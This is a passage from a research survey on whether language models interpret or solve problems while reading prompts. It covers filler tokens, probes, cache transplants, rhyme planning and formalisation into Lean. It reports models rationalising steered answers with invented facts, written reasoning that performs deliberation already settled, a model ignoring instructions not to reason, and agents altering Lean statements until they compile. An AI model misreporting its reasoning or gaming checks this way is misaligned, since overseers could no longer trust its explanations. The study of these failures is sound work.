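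One of these problems asks in how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and so on, which leaves only a short multiplication:

7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105

Another problem is to find the area of an isosceles trapezoid with legs of 30 cm, diagonals of 40 cm and a longer base of 50 cm. It becomes much easier once one notices that a leg, a diagonal and the longer base form a right triangle. Opus 4.5 solved both problems. For a person, much of the difficulty in each is finding the structure, so the model seems to have found it before writing anything. It failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, which looks like a simpler problem.

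Opus 4.5 might also have remembered similar problems. Greenblatt rejected several well-known collections because the model scored 80 to 90% on them regardless of difficulty, a sign that it had memorised answers. Its success rate on the 907 problems fell as their estimated difficulty rose, so memory is unlikely to explain most of its correct answers.

### Reading the prompt again

Repeating a prompt lets a model process the early parts again after it has seen the later ones. Leviathan and colleagues found that this helped in 47 of 70 tests and hurt in none. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were larger when the options came before the question than when they came after it. This is expected with left-to-right attention, because a model that reads such a prompt only once processes the options before it has seen the question.

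Left-to-right attention doesn't fully explain why repeating a prompt helps. Leviathan and colleagues gave models a list of 40 names with many repeats and asked which name stood directly between two others. In another task, they asked for the 25th name in a list of 50. On both tasks, three copies of the prompt often did much better than two. Tokens in the second copy can already attend to the whole prompt, so the third copy adds no information they lacked, but it may give the model more computation to process what it has read. When the models wrote out their reasoning, repetition significantly improved results in only 5 of 28 tests and worsened them in 1.

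The second copy need not be complete. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, repeated only the tokens that were hardest to predict from what came before them. They scored each token by its surprise,

surprise(t_i) = −log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1})

and trained a small network to guess from an early layer which tokens would score highest. They then appended the top 15% to the prompt, after a sentence asking the model to pay attention to them. Qwen2.5 3B averaged 66.9% on seven benchmarks with the plain prompt, 68.3% with the selected tokens and 68.5% with a full second copy.

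The gains are small, but they suggest that the model benefits mainly from re-encoding a few informative words. Widjaja and colleagues point out that repeating the last token is least useful, since that token has already attended to everything before it.

### Meaningless tokens

Greenblatt compared repeating the problem with adding filler. Opus 4.5 answered 45% of the competition problems correctly when each problem appeared once in the prompt, 51% when it appeared five times, and 51% when it appeared once followed by the numbers from 1 to 300. Rows of dots and 300 words of "lorem ipsum" did about as well as the numbers. For this model, the benefit probably comes from the extra positions rather than from repeating the wording.

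Leviathan and colleagues had found no benefit from padding prompts with full stops. The choice of models may explain the difference. Greenblatt tested three of the same ones, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, on nested arithmetic such as

(77 − −56) − (−65 − …)

and none of them gained measurably from filler. Opus 4.5 rose from 47% to 59% on these problems. Even among newer models the two methods can diverge. Ten copies of the problem raised Gemini 3 Pro from 53% to 68%, but filler lowered its score to 32%. GPT-5.2 improved from 25% to 33% with repetition and hardly at all with filler.

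Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, on nested arithmetic and on products of two four-digit numbers. All the prompts included ten solved examples. Six of the models show how much the effect varies:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
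| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The largest gain Baherwani and colleagues report, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably misleading. The model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its responses despite instructions not to. The researchers discarded those responses, and the remaining ones may come from easier problems.

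The choice of filler also matters. The Fibonacci numbers slightly improved Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication, but a list of animals lowered its accuracy from 91% to zero because the model produced very long outputs instead of short answers. Filler tokens can therefore change how a model responds, apart from any extra computation they allow.

Greenblatt cautions that filler might help only with arithmetic, since many of these tests involve it, but later results suggest that it helps with other tasks too. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 questions that require no arithmetic, such as what letter the name of Haryana's capital ends with. Filler raised its accuracy from 61% to 70%. They also cite a later study by Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%.

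### What the model computes at the dots

Brauer and colleagues looked inside DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models, to find out what happens at the filler positions. The biggest improvement came on systems of equations with meaningless variable names. Stripped of the equations in between, one of them looks like this:

ab = 51

da = 2ab − 21

What is 3da − 79?

The model has to find 102, then 81, then 243, then 164. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller on other tasks. For example, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24% at adding the atomic numbers of two elements.

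The researchers first measured attention. Without filler, the position that produces the answer directs up to 15.8% of its attention to the question, peaking at layer 40. With filler, it directs only 3 or 4% to the question at that layer, and 13% to the filler when there are ten dots or 18% when there are a hundred. The filler positions attend to the question and to one another. Information therefore travels from the question to the answer mostly through the filler instead of directly.

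They next applied the logit lens at the filler positions. To give the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, a model has to find 74 and 6 and add them. In problems of this kind, the first number was most readable at the first few dots and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered incorrectly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was not, so the model had looked up the facts but failed to combine them. The Jacobian lens found the numbers at the same layers and positions.

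Brauer and colleagues also used the lens to compare filler with written reasoning on the systems of equations. Without filler, the intermediate values all appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers. With 25 dots, the values kept the same order of depth but were spread across the filler positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. They conclude that computation over filler looks more like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions than like a step-by-step derivation. They base this on a visual comparison for one task, but it is what the theory would predict, since filler adds positions and not layers.

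To test whether the model uses these values, the researchers took pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts to look up, and copied the KV cache at the filler positions from the first question's run into the second's. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the second run's ranking of possible answers, and it became the model's answer in 13% of pairs. On the systems of equations, the first question's answer rose from 236th to 15th place but became the model's answer in only 6% of pairs. Copying the cache changed the model's answer in 35% of the equation pairs, so it disrupted the calculation more often than it redirected it. The model could presumably still draw on the second question, whose cache the researchers had left unchanged.

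A more targeted transplant used questions with two facts. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was most often detected with the lens produced 93% of the effect of copying the whole filler region, while copying the other 41 did little. The values therefore influence the answer from the positions where they are detected with the lens.

These results separate reading from later computation more clearly than most experiments do. The dots have no meaning to interpret and come after the question, so whatever the model computes there is further work on a text it has already read. Some of that work could still count as interpretation. Looking up tungsten's atomic number resembles finding "Texas" in the Dallas prompt, which Gemma-3-4B-it did at the "Dallas" token, but adding the two numbers is harder to describe as reading.

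### Filler before the question and filler that cannot attend to it

If filler helps because the model uses it to work on the question, it should not help when placed before the question, because left-to-right attention gives filler tokens there no information about the problem. Brauer and colleagues found that it did not help on their tasks. Baherwani and colleagues got much the same result with Opus 4.5, using the repeated word "pause" as filler. On multiplication, accuracy was 71.8% without filler, 73.4% with filler before the question and 80.7% with filler after it. On arithmetic, filler before the question lowered accuracy slightly.

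Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) report the opposite in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*. When they inserted long rows of slashes before mathematics problems, all six models they tested scored higher. Most of the gains were small, such as from 72.3% to 74.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of 500 problems. The largest, from 17.6% to 22.8% for Qwen2.5 32B, was on the 2024 edition of a competition with only 30 problems.

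Their explanation does not involve any computation about the question. In the first layer, the slashes take a little attention away from every other token and contribute nearly the same vector everywhere:

new attention output = λ · old attention output + shift

Here λ is slightly below 1. According to Shi and colleagues, this change leaves fewer activations inside the feedforward block close to zero, which strengthens the signals for digits and operators. They obtained similar improvements by moving the activations away from zero directly, without adding tokens. Scores this high on competition problems suggest that the models were writing out solutions, so the effect may have little to do with immediate answering.

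A more direct challenge comes from Baherwani and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-235B. With no solved examples in the prompt, adding a counting sequence as filler after the question raised the model's accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. In this case, the filler cannot have held intermediate results, because nothing at those positions depended on the numbers to be multiplied. They suggest that the filler may instead change how the model distributes its attention, or that the benefit comes from moving the answer to a later position.

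Some evidence also suggests that the same model computes at the filler positions. When it counted the variables in a piece of code, a list of animals as filler helped it more than the Fibonacci numbers did. Probes that averaged over the filler positions predicted the correct answer 70% of the time with animals and 55% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 56% without filler and 20% by chance. The answer was thus easier to decode from the more helpful filler, though probing cannot show that the model used this information.

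Filler evidently helps in more than one way. The cache transplants are strong evidence that DeepSeek V3 uses what it computes at the dots, but they do not show how much of its 30-point gain on the equations depends on those values. Blocking the dots from the question in that task, as Baherwani and colleagues did for multiplication, would show how much of the gain remains.

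## What is already decided when the answer begins

Most current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, so they need not have solved anything by the end of the prompt. They may solve the problem as they write, or the written reasoning may partly report or continue work they began while reading. Researchers can test this by looking for the answer in the model's internal states before it starts writing, and by changing either those states or the written text to see whether the answer changes.

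### Chained variables

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, gave models problems such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?

Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write out every step. For this problem, the models had to copy both equations, work out that B is 5, and substitute it into the equation for A to get 6.

The researchers trained separate probes for every layer and position to read the values of A and B. In Qwen2.5 7B, before the reasoning began, the probes could read B, which takes one addition to compute, with 99.7% accuracy, but A, which takes two, with only 54.7%. The researchers concluded that the model solves one-step parts of a problem while reading and the rest while writing.

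The published version of the study, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), revises this conclusion. In the first version, the same sum could appear in both the training and the test problems, so a probe could learn that "2 + 3" goes with 5 even if the model had not added the numbers. When Kudo and colleagues kept the test sums out of the training set, the probe's accuracy before the reasoning began fell to 50.5% for B and 17.9% for A. Accuracy still rose to nearly 100% during the reasoning, but the model was then about to write the numbers, which may make them easier for a probe to detect.

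The researchers also tested which states the answer depends on. In the first version, they replaced the states at the end of B's equation with states from a problem with a different sum. When the model then wrote its own steps, the final answer always changed. When it had to keep the original steps, the answer followed those steps in all 2,000 test problems. The replacement states also contained the changed number, so the model may have copied a different sum into its reasoning rather than using a stored result.

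The published version supports that explanation. This time the researchers held the surrounding text fixed. Replacing the states at "B = 2 + 3" in the problem had almost no effect on whether Qwen2.5 7B later wrote "B = 5", but replacing the states at the copy of that equation in the reasoning changed the result. In other model families, replacing the states in the problem had a weak effect.

In this task, the models do most of the solving in their written reasoning. This is partly because the worked examples encouraged them to leave every sum for that stage, even though models of this size can add two small numbers immediately when they have to.

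### Answers that are readable early

How early the final answer can be predicted depends on the task. For 12 kinds of task, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict the answer at each point in the written reasoning. The probes did much better than chance within the first few written tokens on questions about common sense and general knowledge, but stayed near chance until the last step or two on tasks that require many explicit steps.

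In one of these tasks, the model has to determine whether a certain digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. Xu and colleagues had trained a version of Qwen2.5 7B to reason about such problems, and it counted through the sequence in writing. The probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last. The limit on serial steps can't explain why the answer was missing until then, because the whole sequence was in the prompt and the limit doesn't apply to counting. The models had apparently not learned to find the answer in one pass, since they also scored near chance when they had to answer immediately.

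Even where an early answer was readable, it was usually less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave without any reasoning. Xu and colleagues infer that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer. The model may instead do some of the work only when it is about to answer. The early signal is still useful. Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning wherever the signal was confident, which happened on 16% of the common-sense questions, 12% of the general-knowledge questions and none of the counting problems, and its average accuracy fell by only 0.03 points.

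Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared a probe that reads the model's states with a second language model that reads only the written reasoning and reports when that text indicates an answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probe could predict the final answer long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident from the start of the reasoning to the end. When asked what people meant by "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one of them hardly changed.

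On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both the probe and the reader of the text started near chance and improved together. This was especially clear for DeepSeek-R1. Models thus often settle on an answer early when a question calls for a fact they know, but do so much less often when they have to combine several steps.

A probe for the final answer can also pick up the candidate the model is about to name, because written reasoning often names several candidates. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied the internal states just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in a synthetic reasoning task. One probe predicted the candidate the model was about to name with 97% accuracy, while another, trained on the final answer, reached only 22%, about chance. High accuracy just before a model names its answer may therefore reflect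 only the next word. This doesn't explain the early answers on MMLU, where Han and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B and found the final answer much easier to decode than the next candidate.

### Predicting success from the prompt

A model's state may indicate whether the model will find an answer, even if the state does not contain the answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on states at the end of the prompt to predict success on mathematics and programming problems. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a problem the model will solve above one it will fail, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average score on mathematics was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the words of the problem. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before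 Generation* (2026) reports 0.88 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a program will work, compared with 0.66 for predicting it from the length of the prompt.

Prompt length is a weak baseline. On Lugoloobi and colleagues' programming problems, a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.86 for one small model, close to the probe's 0.91. Much of the probe's signal on these problems may come from recognising topics that the model handles well or badly.

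Their results on competition mathematics also suggest recognition. They had difficulty ratings for about 4,000 problems, calculated from secondary-school students' results. Probes predicted these ratings from a model's states better than they predicted the model's own success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation was 0.83 or 0.84 with difficulty for students, but between 0.40 and 0.58 with the model's own success. After the model reads a problem, its states apparently contain better information about how hard the problem is for people than about whether the model will solve it.

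As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort went from low to high, it wrote more reasoning and solved more problems, but the probe's score for predicting success from the prompt fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One would expect this if the written reasoning decides more of the outcome at higher effort. However, a more flexible probe still scored 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may only have become harder to extract.

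### Rhymes that are readable but not used

Rhyming couplets make it easy to test whether a model uses what a probe finds about a later word, because the end of the first line restricts how the second can end. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright". In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyming word at the end of the second line much better than probes at the words after the line break.

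They then tried to change the rhyme by copying in states from a version of the line that ended in "fear". Copying the state at the last word often worked, giving second lines such as "and hoped that someone would appear". Copying the state at the line break had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B at any layer, or in any of the smaller models. These models evidently take the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line when they write the second. The line break also attends to that word, so its state can carry information about the rhyme that the model does not use later.

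Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Up to about layer 30 of 62, changing the state at the last word redirected the rhyme. After that, changing the state at the line break redirected it instead, with a peak of 63% of samples at layer 33. Five attention heads carried nearly all the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test used only five pairs of lines, but the difference from the other models is large.

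Other studies suggest that the mechanism depends on the model as well as its size. *Where's the Plan?* found no such effect in the smaller Gemma-3 models, but *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that researchers could steer the rhyme at the line break in the older Gemma 2 9B, though not in Llama 3.1 8B. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no usable rhyme plan at the line break in seven experiments with small open models.

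Even a state that causes a later word may not be a plan for reaching it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) also require the state to shape the words in between so that they lead up to the planned word. They cite earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" influenced both the rhyme and the words before it. A model that finds "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas" can write "is" without it, so this is not planning in their sense.

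Qwen3 models planned ahead mostly over short distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen3-14B wrote "an" because its features for "accountant" were already active, and suppressing those features made "an" less likely. In couplets, even the large Qwen3 models seldom planned far ahead.

### Assessments formed while reading

While reading, a model may also form a judgement about the message instead of working out an answer or a word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a Claude model with its base version. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, changed what the Jacobian lens showed while the model was still reading the user's message.

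In one prompt, the user says they took either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the user had asked for anything, the lens on the post-trained model showed "safe" and "maximum" for the ordinary dose, but "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. On the base model, it showed words such as "pain" and "now" for both doses. The user doesn't say that the larger dose is dangerous, so the post-trained model must have combined the number with stored information about the drug.

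Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in nine messages that mentioned a recent death and asked for practical help, such as advice on preserving a relative's letters. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked near the top in both models during the reply, but they were more prominent in the post-trained model while the models were still processing the message. This may be because a post-trained model no longer has to predict the user's next words, so it can use those positions to prepare its reply.

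Both models gave similar replies, so a sympathetic answer doesn't require an early assessment. Gurnee and colleagues also didn't test whether editing the assessments changed the reply. The results show that interpretation can include an assessment made before it is clear what the user wants, but not how much of the reply depends on that assessment.

### Whether written reasoning solves or reports

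The evidence that written reasoning partly reports an earlier answer is strongest on tasks that need little reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. They trained probes on the last token before the reasoning to predict the model's final answer. On questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sports, the probes scored above 0.9 in 14 of 15 cases, on the same scale as the success probes. On logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most, they scored between 0.69 and 0.88.

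When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they pushed the models' states towards the opposite answer during the reasoning, the models often switched, and some invented facts to support the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) report similar rationalising when they reversed a model's decision about whether to use a software tool.

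But Cox and colleagues applied the push at every written token, so their result doesn't show that the state at the end of the prompt had already fixed the answer. Another of their tests suggests it hadn't. When they replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning that contained a mistake, more than half of each model's answers about anachronisms changed. The models favoured an answer before writing, but the text could still change it, much as Qwen2.5 followed the written steps that contradicted its altered states.

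On harder problems, models do more of the solving in their written reasoning, though they often keep writing after they have solved the problem. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested only problems that a model could not answer correctly without reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and forced an answer. The model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. The jump came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model and after 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. After it, the models often questioned or rechecked the answer but hardly ever changed it.

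When Scalena and colleagues changed 20% of the numbers in the text up to that sentence, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed numbers in the later text. This comparison somewhat understates the later text's role, because the researchers removed that text when they changed the earlier numbers, so the model had no chance to detect the errors. They also found that separate attempts at the same problem mostly produced the same wrong guesses along the way. Reading the problem may make the model favor certain answers from the start, or the guesses may be intermediate results that most solutions produce.

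Some interpretation still happens while the model writes. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about what a print command outputs in Python 3. At first, the probe on DeepSeek-R1 favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence in that answer rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model began comparing the two versions, and both its reasoning and the probe switched to another answer. The prompt had specified Python 3, but the model fully used this detail only when it returned to it in writing.

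## What happens when reading and solving are separated

When a single model reads and solves a problem, both kinds of work pass through the same layers, so we can rarely tell from a wrong answer which one failed. Dividing the work between two systems makes the source of the error easier to find. If a model only restates the problem for a solver that makes no mistakes, any wrong answer must come from the restatement.

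### Programs that solve what a model translates

In *PAL* (2022), an early system of this kind, a language model writes a short Python program for a problem and Python runs it. Its designers had noticed that models often broke a problem down correctly but then made mistakes solving it. This fits Cheng and colleagues' later finding that small models are worse at calculating than at formulating. In *Logic-LM* (2023), the model translates a logic puzzle into symbols and a logic engine derives the answer. In *SatLM* (2023), the model writes down only the conditions an answer must meet, and a solver looks for values that satisfy them.

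These systems divide the work at different points. Suppose that Ann has three times as many stamps as Bob, and that they have 48 together. A program in the style of PAL might read

bob = 48 / 4

ann = 3 × bob

whereas a specification in the style of SatLM needs only

ann = 3 × bob

ann + bob = 48

To write the program, the model has to infer that the stamps form four equal shares, which is most of the solution. The specification, by contrast, follows the problem's wording clause by clause, like the equations in Bobrow's STUDENT. So a model asked only to translate may still do some of the solving, depending on the language it translates into.

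The solver guarantees a correct answer only if the translation is correct. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter runs a wrong program as written, so mistakes in the translation reach the answer unchecked.

### Translating mathematics into formal statements

Researchers have measured such mistakes most carefully in mathematics. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A well-formed Lean statement compiles, but Lean cannot check whether it means the same as the English original.

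*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. The test's results matched the majority verdict of human reviewers on 54 of 59 randomly sampled translations by another system.

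An agent based on GPT-5.2 could search Lean's library and test its drafts. It produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% also passed the test of meaning. Human reviewers confirmed that real translation errors accounted for 23.8 points of this 29.5-point gap. An agent that repairs a statement until it compiles can end up with a different theorem. Access to Lean's error messages greatly increased the number of translations that compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the test of meaning.

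In one such error, the textbook says when an analytic function g, a smooth function of complex numbers, has a logarithm on a region Z. It gives two conditions:

1. g is never zero on Z.
2. g takes every loop in Z to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero.

The agent's Lean version puts the loops of the second condition in the whole complex plane, including zero. Every loop there can shrink to a point, so the condition no longer excludes anything.

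The function g(z) = z on the plane without zero shows the effect. It is never zero there, so it meets the first condition. It fails the second because it maps the unit circle to itself, and that circle cannot shrink to a point without crossing zero. The textbook theorem correctly implies that g has no logarithm on this region, since the logarithm's value changes by 2πi after one trip around the circle. Under the Lean version, g meets both conditions, so the theorem implies that a logarithm exists. The Lean statement is therefore false, and no solver could prove it.

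Newer models make far fewer errors of this kind. When the models worked without tools, the judge, GPT-5.2, accepted 83% of the statements from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% of its own. A closer review of the 54 translations that compiled but that the judge had rejected found real errors in only four. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly assessing its own work. Lean gave the review some independent support by proving that the two translations were equivalent in nine pairs where the judge had graded them differently.

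Graduate mathematics is harder to translate, because many of its concepts are missing from Lean's library and the model has to define them first. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on material from 103 graduate textbooks. At best, they correctly translated 9.8% of theorems and exercises and 16.7% of definitions. On about 700 items with the longest chains of prerequisites, the best model got 2.6% right. These were not the strongest models of 2026. An agent system described in *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalised all seven target theorems from two research papers, including their proofs.

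Translating a statement can be more error-prone than proving it. In *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical computer science research, 31% of the formal statements needed revision, compared with 15% of the formal proofs and 13% of the proofs in English. This may be partly because Lean immediately rejects a faulty proof, but there is no comparable check on a statement's meaning.

A bad translation can also make the solver look better than it is. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) gives two scores for each pair of translator and prover, because some proofs that pass Lean's check prove only a much simplified version of the problem. *Mathesis* (2025) reports that its translator and prover solved 64.3% of one set of competition problems but 18.0% of a set based on the Chinese university entrance exam. It also reports that success depended heavily on the translator.

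Sometimes people discover what a statement should say only by trying to formalise or solve it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of open problems written in Lean. Its maintainers regularly run AI systems on the problems, partly to expose faulty statements. Erdős Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k−2)th power of any prime. Attempts to formalise it showed that the question needed further conditions, such as k being greater than 3 and not a power of two. A literal translation would have preserved the flaw, so the translators had to do some mathematics to work out what the question should have been.

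Mathematicians who wanted to prove another of Erdős's conjectures found that its published Lean version was subtly wrong. They then proved several extra facts to check that their own statement meant what they intended (*Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, 2025). In both cases, people improved their interpretation by working on the problem.

### A large reader with a small writer

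Another way to divide the work is to let a large network read the prompt and a small one write the answer. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, built such a pair, known as T5Gemma, from Google's Gemma 2 models. The reader, or encoder, has 9 billion parameters, and its attention runs in both directions. The writer, or decoder, has 2 billion and attends to the reader's final states at every token it produces. The researchers trained the two parts together and compared them with pairs of equal size:

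| Task | 2B reader, 2B writer | 9B reader, 2B writer | 9B reader, 9B writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 75.6 | 84.6 | 85.6 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 51.2 | 66.2 | 75.2 |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 41.7 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 51.9 | 51.6 | 74.7 |
| Average of 17 tasks | 52.0 | 57.3 | 66.3 |

Enlarging the reader while keeping the 2B writer gives nine-tenths of the possible gain on BoolQ, less than a quarter on GSM8K and none on BBH. On BBH the models write out their reasoning, so the small writer has to carry out the steps itself. The pattern was similar after further training to follow instructions, with the three pairs scoring 70.7, 73.8 and 88.6 on GSM8K.

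Extra training does not fully account for the benefit of a separate reader. Training the ordinary 2B model on another 6 trillion tokens raised its average only to 48.6, below the 49.7 of the pair with a 2B reader and a 2B writer. The reader also benefits from seeing the whole prompt at every position, since the pair's average fell by 4.1 points when the reader's attention ran only from left to right. This may also be why repeating a prompt helps ordinary models.

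The small loss on BoolQ shows that the larger reader's states contain nearly everything a small writer needs, but not whether they contain an interpretation or a finished solution. The reader has 42 layers and processes the passage and the question together, so it could compute the yes-or-no answer itself and leave the writer only to express it. A large loss is also ambiguous, because a small writer may be unable to use a good interpretation. The results therefore don't establish that BoolQ depends on reading and BBH on solving. It would help to test a small reader with a large writer, and a large reader that sees the passage but not the question.

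Bergner, Skliar and colleagues (2024), in *Think Big, Generate Quick*, had earlier combined a large reader with a much smaller writer, but left the reader's weights unchanged. A small network converts the reader's states into a form the writer can use. These converted states are added to the writer's own encoding of the prompt, so the writer also has direct access to the words.

On translation from English, the large model scored 31.94 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The small model scored 29.93 alone and 31.54 with the large model as its reader, which closed about four-fifths of the gap. The pair generated text about four times as fast as the large model alone. On 80 varied instructions, a much larger reader closed less of the gap, raising the small model from 62.3% to 73.4% of the large model's score.

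Bergner and colleagues also tried very small writers. One with a single layer gained about 10 BLEU points from the large reader, so the reader's states must supply much that such a writer cannot compute. They also trained only the network connecting the two models, keeping both the reader's and the writer's weights fixed. This setup scored 30.27 BLEU, while other methods that trained the same number of parameters without a large reader reached at most 26.36. The benefit therefore came from the reader's states, not just from the additional trained weights. But the reader had already learned to translate, so its states may have included preparation for the French or German sentence as well as the meaning of the English one.

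### Irrelevant details and unstated goals

Researchers can also study reading without dividing a model in two, by writing prompts that are easy to solve but easy to misread. Some of these prompts add an irrelevant detail, like the misleading clauses in Qu and Gomes's experiment. Others leave out the fact that decides the answer. For example, in February 2026, many people asked chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

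In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash, 11 of the 53 models correctly chose driving on the first try, and only five did so ten times out of ten. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose to drive. Perplexity's Sonar initially gave the right answer for a reason unrelated to the car. Its explanation was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution.

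Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested whether distance mattered to seven open models when it shouldn't. For each distance d they computed

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A model that has understood why the car must be there should prefer driving at every distance. Instead, s(d) fell with distance for the car wash much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop:

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

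The constant δ was negative, so the purpose of the trip pushed the models towards driving, but in six of them this effect was too weak to outweigh a short distance. These six switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B always favoured driving, but mainly because it showed little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit reverses the right choice, such as replacing a couch with a lamp that one person can carry. They scored each model by

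S = p(C | the hidden constraint applies) − p(C | the edit removes it)

where C is the choice that the constraint requires. A model that always chooses C gets every question of the first kind right and still scores 0. Claude Opus 4.6 chose C every time the constraint applied, but also in 18% of cases when it did not, for a score of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.88 and the human raters 0.87. The human figure is somewhat too high, because the researchers had kept only questions on which the raters agreed.

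Current models do much better on easy questions in general, although a few errors of this kind remain. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people but that some earlier model had answered wrongly. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on a single try, Gemini 4 Neon 96.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.4%. Most wrong answers came from misperceiving images. In about 8% of wrong answers, or less than 1% of all responses, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. These shares are approximate because a language model classified the errors.

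Models have a related difficulty with missing information, which a good reader should notice and ask about. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models received a robot's incomplete list of goals and had to work out what else the robot's user wanted. They rarely asked questions unless the prompt told them to.

### Whether written reasoning corrects the reading

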